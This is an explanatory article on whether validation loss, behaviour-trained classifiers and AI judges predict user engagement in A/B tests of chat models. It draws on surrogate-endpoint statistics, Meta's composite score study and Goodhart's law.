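A reliability of 0.10 is realistic. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured 0.104 for a long-term outcome across 262 past experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Some of those experiments were so much more informative than the rest that, for a typical proxy, the full set provided only about as much information as ten experiments.

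A company can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. In the first row, this turns 0.25 back into 0.8. But the correction also widens the margin of error. With twenty models and 10,000 users each, the corrected 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to above 1, so the company would learn almost nothing.

Validation loss does have one advantage over proxies that come from the A/B test itself. Suppose that a company uses first-week messages to predict day-30 retention. If chance puts unusually keen users in one arm, both numbers will be high there, and the proxy will seem to have predicted retention. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that running more experiments does not remove this bias. If each experiment has $n$ users, split equally between two arms,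 the expected result is

$$\text{observed covariance} = \text{true covariance} + \frac{4}{n} \times \text{covariance between users}$$

The second term shrinks only if the experiments get bigger. A developer computes validation loss on fixed text, so random variation in which users are sampled can't affect it. This noise can therefore hide a link between loss and engagement, but it will not systematically create one.

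This makes it easy to compare the two kinds of proxy unfairly. To test fairly whether loss or first-week messages better predicts retention, a company could randomly split the users in each arm, count messages in one half and measure retention in the other. Provenzano used such splits to score methods of choosing a proxy. When data from the same customers were used both to make the decision and to measure its payoff, the apparent benefit of the simplest method rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

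Subtracting the shared noise with a formula is riskier. In simulations based on Zalando's archive, leaving the noise in ranked 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, while the most aggressive correction ranked 64% correctly. At Zalando, proxies that shared more noise with the long-term outcome also tended to be better, so the corrections removed useful information. At another company, the shared noise could be misleading, and the corrections might help.

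### Prentice's criterion

In medicine, a surrogate is a quick measurement that stands in for a slower outcome, as tumor shrinkage might for survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. According to *Informed decision‐making*, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

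The main condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. Let $W$ be the treatment a person received, $Y$ the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $X$ anything known about the person beforehand. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write the condition as

$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$$

which means that among similar people with the same value of the surrogate, knowing who got which treatment does not help to predict the outcome. If two patients' tumors shrank by the same amount, the one who took the new drug should have the same chance of survival as the one who took the old drug. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

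A hospital with data on all three variables can check the condition, because tumors shrink by different amounts within each group. A chat company can't do this with validation loss, because every user of a given model has the same value. If model A has a loss of 2.50 and model B a loss of 2.45, the company can't find users of A and B with the same loss to compare.

The theory rules out this situation with a second condition, called overlap. At each value of the surrogate, the probability of having received the treatment must lie strictly between 0 and 1:

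$$0 < \Pr(W = 1 \mid S = s, X = x) < 1$$

Validation loss identifies which model a user was assigned, so the probability of assignment to a given model, conditional on loss, is always 0 or 1. This violates the overlap condition. Without that condition, loss would pass Prentice's test automatically, but so would the models' version numbers, because they also identify the model.

Calculating a separate loss for each user, based on how well each model predicts that user's conversations, would not solve the problem. These losses would vary within an arm, but mostly because some people's conversations are more predictable than others'. Someone who has the same chat every evening might have a low loss under both models and also be a loyal user. A correlation between loss and engagement that arose this way would reflect users' habits and would not show what happens when the company lowers a model's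 loss.

The company can test a version of the condition across models by checking whether models with the same loss have the same engagement. Pretraining loss failed this test at Chai, where Pygmalion was more engaging than the usual chatbot despite having the same loss. The condition might still hold approximately among models with the same later training and decoding.

### Effects across trials

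Because of these difficulties, medical statisticians often ask whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) calls this relationship trial-level surrogacy. Individual-level surrogacy means only that patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome.

In breast cancer research, a surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes can be a poor predictor of treatments' effects on those outcomes. One such surrogate is having no detectable cancer in the tissue removed during surgery after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who met this criterion were less than half as likely as others to have a relapse or similar event at any given time (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across the trials, a treatment's effect on this surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect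 on later events (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%). Survival without the disease returning was a much better surrogate for another kind of breast cancer treatment. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, effects on this surrogate explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival (95% confidence interval 67% to 100%).

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate can predict how individual patients will do without predicting a treatment's effect. A patient with a less dangerous tumor may do well on both the surrogate and survival, whatever the treatment. The treatment may also affect survival in ways that bypass the surrogate, or doctors may respond to a poor surrogate result by treating the patient more aggressively.

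A good result can also become outdated. Ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer suggested that a treatment's effect on survival without the cancer growing explained 98% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. By then, patients whose cancer grew had more treatments available, which weakened the connection. Similarly, a link between loss and engagement could weaken as chat products add search, pictures or memory, which affect users but not the loss.

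Testing whether validation loss is a valid proxy for engagement requires trial-level evidence, with one trial for each comparison of models. Validation loss describes the model people received, not how they responded to it, so it is more like a drug's dose than like tumor shrinkage. Researchers learn whether a higher dose works better by comparing groups that received different doses. A chat company would likewise have to compare groups of users who received models with different losses.

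### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can also improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials showed that it significantly increased deaths from heart disease.

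A chat model could do the same if lower loss improved its replies but the larger model was so slow that users left. The paradox can also arise without any side effect, because the users who get better replies may not be the ones whose decision to return depends on quality. Suppose a new model writes better replies for 80 of 100 users, all of whom would have come back anyway, and worse replies for the other 20, five of whom leave as a result. Average quality has gone up, and better quality never drives anyone away, but retention has fallen by five percentage points.

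### Combining early signs into an index

A company can get a faster answer from an A/B test by predicting long-term retention from users' early behavior. Athey and colleagues combine several short-term outcomes into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome that past data would lead one to expect:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The company estimates this function from old records of users whose long-term outcomes it knows. It then computes the index for every user in a new A/B test and compares the averages of the two arms.

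Suppose that in a chat app's old logs, day-60 retention is 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra first-week message and 3 points higher for each extra active day. If a new model adds 0.5 messages and 0.1 active days, the index predicts a gain of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.4$ percentage points in day-60 retention.

The prediction is right if the company assigned users fairly, the early measures capture the whole effect of the new model, and early behavior means the same thing in the new test as in the old logs. Athey and colleagues illustrate the last condition with clickbait. In records of informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy, so an index based on clicks would wrongly predict more sales from an ad that only tricks people into clicking. Message counts could mislead in the same way, because a chatbot that needed three attempts to understand a request would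 add messages.

The early measures may also share a cause with retention, such as how much free time a user has. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this makes the index overestimate long-term effects, and that short-term engagement could rise while long-term retention falls.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They hid the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and built the index from three others. With data from Riverside's first six quarters, they recovered the program's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the actual nine-year results.

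Validation loss can't simply be added to the index as another early measure. If everyone in the old logs used the same model, loss doesn't vary, and no regression can estimate its effect. If the logs cover five models released one after another, loss takes only five values, and its effect is mixed up with those of the season, the app's growth and everything else that changed between releases.

### Learning from past experiments

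A company with a large archive can check which proxies have tracked long-term results before. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this at Google with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

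Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. "Noise" is the variance of the sampling error in the measured effect on the proxy, and "signal" is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments. A proxy can therefore fail because its measured effects are too noisy or because its true effects correlate weakly with those on the long-term outcome.

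Google tried three proxies and two ways of combining them. The table gives the results on tests held out from the fitting. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the proxy showed a significant effect. The proxy score rises with significant effects in the same direction as the long-term outcome and falls with those in the opposite direction.

| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
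| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older combination | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Metric 1 usually agreed with the long-term outcome but rarely showed an effect, while metric 2 often showed an effect but agreed with the outcome less. The new combination gives more weight to the noisier but better-aligned metric in larger experiments, where noise matters less. Google's tests had roughly a million to a hundred million users.

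Even the best quality, 0.302, is low. If effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, a proxy that good gets the direction right about 60% of the time. Validation loss on a large text has almost no noise, so its quality would be close to $\rho$. It would need a $\rho$ of about 0.95 to get the direction right 90% of the time.

A company can use a proxy and the real outcome together. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives a way to weight the two, giving the proxy more weight when true treatment effects on it have moved more closely with those on the long-term outcome. Chou concludes that a company with an excellent proxy should run more and smaller experiments if large ones are costly.

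Netflix tested the simplest proxy for a long-term outcome, which is the same outcome measured sooner. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data from 1,098 arms in tests of personalization algorithms to predict each arm's effect over 63 days. They then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data.

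The early prediction agreed with the 63-day result in about 95% of arms. High agreement was partly to be expected, because about 79% of arms had no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The early prediction found no clear effect in about 86.5% of arms. With those two shares, agreement could be at most 92.5%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.

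The results for launches are more informative. For every 100 arms that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, it would have launched 65 based on the early prediction, plus about 17 others. None of those others was significantly harmful over the 63 days. Using the early prediction, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, but it could run up to four times as many tests because each would last two weeks instead of nine. Zhang and colleagues at Netflix conclude that the faster tests are probably worth it, assuming that extra tests take few resources and that the ideas for them would be just as good.

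Netflix later built a better short-term metric by combining several measures. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, checked the metric against 123 past tests, and Netflix adopted it.

Early engagement is therefore a strong alternative to validation loss once a test is running. Loss would be most useful before the test, for choosing which checkpoints to try. A company can use its archive of tests to measure how well loss guides that choice only if it recorded the loss of every model it tested, on the same text.

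### Short tests and changing users

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. It mainly discusses changes to recommendation systems, but notes that chat companies may face a similar problem when they change a model or its instructions.

The experts thought that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-term ones, but reversals do happen, especially with changes to the quality of content. When Facebook began sending only its most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the app at first but more after a year. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A better chatbot might also lower engagement at first and raise it later, and a one-week test would show only the drop.

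Changes in the size of an effect are more common. A new model may attract extra use because it is new. Pinterest's notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. If every new model gets the same temporary boost, A/B tests can still validly rank new models against each other, but not against the old model.

Other effects take time to build up. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half of its final size. If the remaining gap halves every month, only 15% of the full effect is present on the seventh day. Detecting an effect that small takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. Li and colleagues found no significant reversals between day three and day seven at Meta, but that doesn't rule out changes in the second month.

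Short tests also include too many heavy users. Suppose that half of an app's users come every day and half come once a month. A one-week test will include all of the daily users but only about 23% of the monthly users, so 81% of the people in the test will be daily users. If a new model raises engagement by 2% among daily users and lowers it by 3% among monthly users, the test will show a gain of about 1%. Across all users, the model lowers engagement by 0.5%, if both groups count equally.

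The mix of users also changes after the test, as new people join and others leave. Early users of a role-playing app may love long, literary replies that later users find tiresome. So a link between loss and engagement that a company measured on last year's users might not hold for this year's.

The experts also agreed that a surrogate usually works only for the kind of experiment it came from. Suppose past tests show that seven-day engagement predicts 60-day engagement. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seventh day, but the figure would then no longer predict 60-day engagement. Similarly, a link between loss and engagement among checkpoints may not help a team compare system prompts, because changing the prompt leaves the model's weights and its usual validation loss unchanged.

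### An experiment that would test the link

A company with enough users could test directly whether validation loss predicts engagement, starting with models from a single recipe. It would train one architecture on one mixture of data and save models after different amounts of training. It would then give each model the same final reduction in learning rate, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models would use the same decoding settings and hardware, and since they are the same size, they would reply at about the same speed.

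The models' losses should cover a wide range, which makes a link easier to detect. But about half of the models should have losses close to the lowest, since those are the models a team would have to choose between. Repeating some training runs with a different random seed would show how much engagement varies between models with nearly the same loss. Giving one model to two separate groups of users would show how much engagement varies by chance alone.

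The company should choose the validation text before the test starts, because if it tried ten texts afterwards, one might match the engagement results by luck. It should compute loss both after pretraining and after the last stage of training, because either could be the better proxy. It should record reply length but not force it to be equal across models, since longer replies may be one way a better-trained model keeps users.

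Under the assumptions in the noise table, 17 models with 160,000 users each would probably be enough to show that a link exists, but would give only a very rough estimate of its strength. Forty models with the same number of users each, or 6.4 million users in total, would typically give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1 for the true correlation. Few products could include that many people in a test, especially as some would get a noticeably worse chatbot. Measuring active days among existing users, and adjusting for how active each person was before the test, would reduce the number of users needed.

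All the models should run at the same time, so that holidays and news affect them equally, and each user should keep the same model for at least 60 days. Recruiting occasional users over a full month would reduce the bias toward heavy users. Keeping three or four of the models running for six months would show whether the early ranking lasts.

If engagement rose as loss fell, the company would know that more training under this recipe makes the chatbot more engaging and that loss tracks the improvement. But the number of training steps might predict engagement just as well. To test whether loss helps predict engagement beyond what the number of steps does, the company needs a second set of models that reach similar losses in different ways, such as a small model trained for longer and a large one trained briefly, or models trained on different data. It could add a short delay to the faster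 models to equalize reply times.

The company could then fit

$$E_{rj} = a_r + b\,L_{rj} + u_{rj} + \varepsilon_{rj}$$

where $E_{rj}$ is the engagement of model $j$ from recipe $r$ and $L_{rj}$ is its loss. The slope $b$ shows how engagement changes with loss within a recipe, and should be negative if lower loss helps. The term $a_r$ is whatever else makes a recipe more or less engaging, $u_{rj}$ is what remains particular to the model, and $\varepsilon_{rj}$ is the error from having a limited number of users.

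If $b$ is clearly negative and the $u_{rj}$ are small, loss can rank checkpoints from the same recipe. To compare recipes, the differences in $a_r$ must also be small, or loss will sometimes rank the worse recipe higher, as in the example with recipes A and B. Ten recipes with four checkpoints each would give forty arms but only ten data points for comparing recipes. The most direct check would be to leave out one recipe at a time, fit the equation to the other nine with a single shared $a$, and see whether loss predicts where the missing recipe's models rank.

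## Do scores trained on user behaviour predict engagement better?

Li and colleagues at Meta compared an offline score with the results of many A/B tests on a chat assistant. The score came from a classifier trained on user behaviour to predict whether users will return. On its own, it usually predicted the wrong winner when recent tests compared models from different capability tiers, even though training on user behaviour should give it an advantage over validation loss, which only measures how well a model predicts text. It did better with similar models, and best overall when the researchers combined it with other facts about the models.

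### How Meta's score works

Meta trained the classifier on logged conversations to predict, from the messages so far and the assistant's latest response, whether the user would return within six hours. To compare a new model with the current one, Meta gives both the same 4,832 test cases, each the beginning of a real conversation cut off after a user message. Each model writes the next response, and the classifier scores it. The raw classifier score for the pair is the difference between the two models' average scores.

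A formula then turns the raw score into a predicted effect on engagement:

$$\hat{\Delta} = d\,(\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4)$$

The four $z$ terms are facts that Meta knows before the A/B test, the $\beta$ terms are their weights, and $d$ adjusts for the length of the test. One fact is the raw classifier score, and another is whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. Li and colleagues don't disclose the weights or all four facts, but they mention using the amount of formatting and the number of tokens in the responses. They call the result the composite.

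Li and colleagues chose this formula from 32 versions by checking how well each fitted past A/B tests. They then froze it, so later results could not influence the weights.

To decide whether a prediction is firm enough to act on, they redraw the test cases at random 10,000 times and recompute the prediction each time. The composite predicts a winner only if the interval containing the middle 95% of the results excludes zero. This interval accounts for the choice of test cases but not for randomness in the models' responses or uncertainty in the weights, so it does not forecast the range in which the A/B result will fall.

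### Three alignments

Li and colleagues argue that three conditions must hold before a score like this can predict the result of an A/B test. They don't discuss validation loss, so the comparisons with it below extend their argument.

The label that the classifier learns to predict must represent the outcome that the company wants. Li and colleagues warn that later steps can't repair a bad label, even if the classifier predicts it accurately. Meta's label is a return within six hours, but its A/B tests measured engagement over seven days. Early returns could rise while weekly engagement fell if people came back because the first answer was wrong, then gave up on the assistant later in the week. Validation loss is much further removed from engagement, because its "label" is the next token in someone else's text and doesn't involve a user's decision.

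The classifier must also detect real differences between candidate models, including behavior that the logs don't contain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be misleading if the model later scores very different responses. Meta's classifier does at least score the responses each candidate writes. Validation loss is calculated without those responses, so it misses habits like the constant questions from Hugging Face's chatbot.

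Finally, the test cases and the method of averaging must preserve the differences that appear in the A/B test. Many turns are greetings or simple requests that any model can handle. Meta therefore had a language model read whole conversations and pick turns where a weaker and a stronger assistant would probably respond differently, and where the response could affect how well the conversation went for the user. This selection helped more when the test set was small. With 100 cases, selected turns gave an F1 (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for random ones. With 1,000 cases, the gap was only about three points.

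A developer could compute validation loss only at turning points too, but the score would still not depend on the candidate's own replies.

### The test on 113 contrasts

The main test used the 113 contrasts from eight experiments that Meta ran after freezing the formula. Li and colleagues summarize the results with F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of calls that a clear A/B effect confirmed, and recall is the share of clear effects that the score correctly called. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

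$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls} + \text{clear effects}}$$

The composite made 75 calls, 58 of them correct, and the A/B tests showed 68 clear effects. Its precision was therefore 77.3% (58/75), its recall 85.3% (58/68), and its F1 81.1% (116/143). All 17 incorrect calls were on pairs for which the A/B test found no clear effect, so none pointed in the wrong direction.

| Models compared | Score | Calls | Clear effects | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
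|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 contrasts | Raw classifier | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| | Composite | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| Different tiers (35) | Raw classifier | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Composite | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Raw classifier | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Composite | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The raw classifier did slightly worse overall than chance. Flipping a coin for all 113 contrasts would get about 34 of the 68 clear effects right, for an F1 of 38%.

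Simple accuracy can be misleading in this kind of test because results often favor one side. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes language models that predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. In published collections of such tests, the new page usually wins, so a model that always picks the new page is right about 75% to 85% of the time but is useless.

In Meta's tests, too, most of the clear effects went in the same direction. Always predicting that direction would have been right for 71% of the clear effects in 286 earlier contrasts. When the composite predicted a direction for one of these effects, it was right 155 times and wrong twice. This is far better than the simple rule, although Li and colleagues had used some of those experiments to develop the formula.

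### Models from different tiers

All 31 of the raw classifier's wrong-direction calls came from comparing models in different capability tiers. Its wrong-direction calls in the first five experiments after the freeze had also all come from such comparisons. Those experiments contained 90 contrasts, 22 of them between tiers. The raw classifier got the direction wrong on all 22, while the composite got it right on all of them.

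These results are less independent than they look. The five experiments contain 55, 28, 3, 3 and 1 contrasts, which are the numbers of pairs that 11, 8, 3, 3 and 2 arms can form, so Meta seems to have compared every arm with every other. The classifier got the direction wrong in 10, 7, 2, 2 and 1 of these contrasts, as would happen if one model in each experiment came from a different tier than the rest. If so, it misjudged five models rather than 22, or fewer if Meta tested the same model more than once. The main test's 113 contrasts likewise probably come from about 41 arms.

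The classifier was most misleading when its scores were highest. In the 22 contrasts it got backwards, it favored the candidate by 0.43 to 0.71 on its scale, whereas 90% of its scores in earlier comparisons between tiers were below 0.16. It was mostly right in those earlier comparisons, with 57 correct and six in the wrong direction. But all six errors were among the eight comparisons with the highest scores, none of which it got right, so an unusually large lead was already a warning sign before the later tests.

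Li and colleagues don't identify the cause. A model from another tier might write responses unlike the logged ones the classifier was trained on, which would make the classifier's scores less reliable. Users may instead have disliked something that isn't in the classifier's input, such as a slower reply.

The composite avoided these mistakes because its formula included the tier. When Li and colleagues removed the tier, all 22 calls were wrong again. When they kept only the tier, F1 on the 90 contrasts was 97.8%, higher than the full composite's 77.2%. But this tier-only version used the full composite's intervals. With an interval based only on how well the tier had predicted earlier tests, it would have made no calls.

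This result is relevant to validation loss because capability tier isn't based on user behavior either. A company could add validation loss to a similar formula and use past A/B tests to set its weight. Higher-tier models probably also have lower loss, so Meta's results may contain evidence about whether lower loss goes with higher engagement. But Li and colleagues don't say whether users engaged more with the higher or the lower tier.

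### Similar models

In comparisons between models in the same tier, the composite made only two more correct calls than the raw classifier, 25 against 23. A team comparing twenty checkpoints from one training run is making this kind of comparison. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the composite's advantage in F1 ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so it may not have helped at all. The composite's own F1 ranged from 5% to 89% across the resamples.

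The classifier's score does seem to help distinguish between similar models. In the 211 earlier contrasts within a tier, the raw score gave 84 correct predictions and two in the wrong direction. The classifier was trained on return visits rather than on the results of these tests, so the agreement is unlikely to come from fitting a formula to them.

False alarms are the more common problem. Across both sets of experiments after the freeze, the composite made 54 calls on models in the same tier, and the A/B tests confirmed only 25 of them. In the first five experiments, one of the 68 contrasts within a tier had a clear effect. The composite missed it and made 12 calls on other pairs.

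Some of these calls may have been right about effects too small for the A/B test to detect. For the 286 earlier contrasts, Li and colleagues checked how much of each A/B test's confidence interval lay on the side the composite had predicted. The average across all its calls was 94%. Since that counts correct calls as 100%, the others must have averaged about 65%. We would expect an average of 50% if there were no real effects, so these calls probably contained some information, but not much.

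Researchers in other fields have also had trouble telling similar systems apart. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examines ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. For pairs of systems with the small score differences that researchers usually see in practice, the paper's best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was close to zero.

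Meta uses the composite to rank checkpoints and system prompts for testing. In its rankings of the 286 earlier contrasts, 19 of the 21 top places and 15 of the 21 bottom places were correct. In the four most recent of those experiments, which Li and colleagues had not used to choose the formula, all seven top places were correct. But these rankings mix comparisons within and between tiers, so the composite might be less accurate for checkpoints from a single run.

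### Is the classifier better than an AI judge?

Meta also had five other ways of scoring its assistant offline, some using AI models as judges and others using fixed rules. Li and colleagues compared them on 157 contrasts from seven experiments:

| Offline score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 72.7% | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Raw classifier | 61.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Evaluator A | 44.4% | 49.2% | 46.7% |
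| Evaluator B | 44.3% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Evaluator C | 45.2% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Evaluator D | 21.0% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Evaluator E | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The composite beat the best of the five by 25.7 points (range 10.7 to 40.3 across resampled experiments). The raw classifier's lead over the best of the five was only 8.3 points, and its range includes zero (−2.3 to 11.2). So the study doesn't establish that training on user behavior is better than asking an AI judge. The composite also used the tier and other facts about the models, and Li and colleagues don't test whether adding the same facts to a judge's score would work as well. The scores for A and B are approximate because software read them from screenshots.

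There is better evidence that the classifier improves predictions when added to the other inputs. Li and colleagues refitted simpler versions of the formula and tested them on 84 contrasts from later experiments. F1 was 48.2% with only the tier, 63.9% with only the classifier and 77.7% with both. The full composite reached 87.3%. But the classifier's F1 varied from 80.0% in one of the two large experiments to 28.6% in the other.

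### Simulating more of the conversation

Each of the 4,832 test cases involves a single response, so they can't show what happens as a conversation continues. In a separate study, Li and colleagues had a language model play the user for up to eight more turns. They scored every response with the classifier and averaged the scores. The table compares results for 1,000 cases with 130 A/B contrasts.

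| Simulated user turns | F1 | Top places filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.8% |

Li and colleagues used a different scoring rule here, so these percentages are not comparable with the main results. The pattern still makes sense, because a few more turns give a model time to get confused, repeat itself or recover from a misunderstanding. Eight turns may be too many because the simulated user drifts from what a real user would say. More conversations also became too long for the classifier to score.

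Scoring several turns of fewer conversations worked better than scoring only the first response in more of them. With 1,000 responses to score, following 250 conversations through three extra turns gave an F1 of 79.8%, while scoring 1,000 first responses gave 68.2%. Even scoring the first response in all 5,000 available cases gave only 77.6%.

Li and colleagues chose the best number of turns using the same A/B tests that they used to measure the gain, so the reported gain is probably too high. In a broader set of 218 contrasts, three extra turns improved F1 by 6.6 points, with a range of −6.7 to 23.7. Simulation also didn't fix the problem with different tiers. In the first five experiments after the freeze, the raw classifier with simulated turns predicted the wrong direction six or seven times and was correct at most once.

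### What the study leaves open

All the results come from one assistant at one company. Other companies can copy the method but not the formula, because Li and colleagues withhold its weights. Even with the weights, the formula might not work on a product with different users or different kinds of models.

Meta made each prediction before the corresponding A/B test, so it could not have changed a prediction to match the result. However, Li and colleagues chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. The split is convincing because the same reversal appeared in two sets of experiments, but the results within tiers are less clear, and an analysis planned in advance would be stronger evidence about them.

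The study also includes only models that Meta tested. If Meta had rejected a good checkpoint because of its score, the mistake would not appear in the data. A company could estimate how often this happens by reserving a few test slots for candidates chosen at random.

### What held-out accuracy can guarantee

Li and colleagues don't report how accurately their classifier predicted return visits in conversations it had not seen. That accuracy would be less useful than one might expect for judging how well the classifier compares models.

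Suppose half of an app's users are regulars, who return 90% of the time, and half are casual users, who return 10% of the time. A classifier that can tell from a user's messages which group they belong to will predict returns with 90% accuracy, without using the assistant's responses. But a classifier that ignores the responses will give two chat models the same average score on the same test cases, even if users would like one of them much more.

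High accuracy can also come from information that is missing when a company compares new models offline. In *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, Meng, Yue and Glass (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish four outcomes: the assistant fulfilled the request, needed more information, misunderstood so that the user had to repeat it, or failed so that the user gave up. They used 4,000 conversations with four assistants, including Google Home. Several classifiers were right about 84% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the most common outcome. One classifier's F1, averaged over the four outcomes, rose from 0.58 to 0.67 when it was given the user's next message as well as the request and the assistant's response. The next message would often show whether the response had worked, but a new model's response to a test case has no next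 message from a real user. Meng and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out conversations, not against A/B tests.

Conversely, a score that is often wrong about individual responses can be accurate on average. Suppose a classifier's estimate of the return probability is typically off by 20 percentage points, with errors that are independent across responses. Over 4,832 cases, the difference between two models' averages would typically be off by only 0.4 points, so the classifier could easily detect a true difference of two points. But if it overrates every response from one model by three points, adding cases won't remove that error. The raw classifier's mistakes between tiers look like this second kind of error, since nearly all of them went in the same direction.

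*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows that an AI judge can agree poorly with people on individual responses and still rank whole models much as they do. The study compared five judges' verdicts on responses from nine systems with people's votes. Median agreement on individual verdicts was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the typical judge put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as people did. The two best judges got 34 pairs right and the worst got 21, so averaging over many responses doesn't always make up for a weak judge's errors.

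A classifier can do well on both tests if the action it predicts is closely tied to the response. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, predicted which of Meta AI's responses would get a heart reaction. Across ten models, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in A/B tests. They warn that retention can be much harder to predict because it is a long-term outcome. Short-term signals can also be unreliable. Nie and colleagues gave theirs only a supporting role in training because the signals were still noisy after extensive filtering.

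A classifier with good held-out accuracy will make similarly good predictions about new conversations as long as the users and the assistant stay much the same, but it may not be able to tell which of two new models users will prefer. To find out whether it can, a company has to compare the classifier's scores with the results of A/B tests of models that differ as much as the ones it wants to choose between.

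## Why does a proxy fail once models are chosen or trained by it?

Past A/B tests can show how well a score predicted engagement among models that a company built without using the score. Once the company chooses or trains models by the score, it gets models with unusually high scores, and some of them score highly for reasons that don't matter to users. The score can then predict engagement less accurately than it did in those tests.

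This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four variants. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure, extremal Goodhart from cases unlike those observed before, causal Goodhart from actions that change how the measure relates to the goal, and adversarial Goodhart from people with their own goals.

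### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

In regressional Goodhart, a score equals the outcome a company wants plus random error, so the model with the highest score is probably good but probably also had a favorable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

Suppose a team measures score and outcome in standard deviations from the average, and both follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$. A model with a score of $m$ then has an expected outcome of $\rho m$. The highest of 20 scores averages 1.87, so if the correlation is 0.5, the top-scoring model's expected outcome is only 0.93. The table gives this expected outcome for other cases.

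| Correlation | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.49 | 2.01 |
| 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Suppose day-30 retention averages 10% across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A team that picks the best-scoring of 20 checkpoints, using a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with retention, can expect retention of 10.09%. The checkpoint with the highest retention would have about 10.19%. Improving the score can also help more than adding candidates, since picking from five checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 gives the same expected retention as picking from 20 with a correlation of 0.5.

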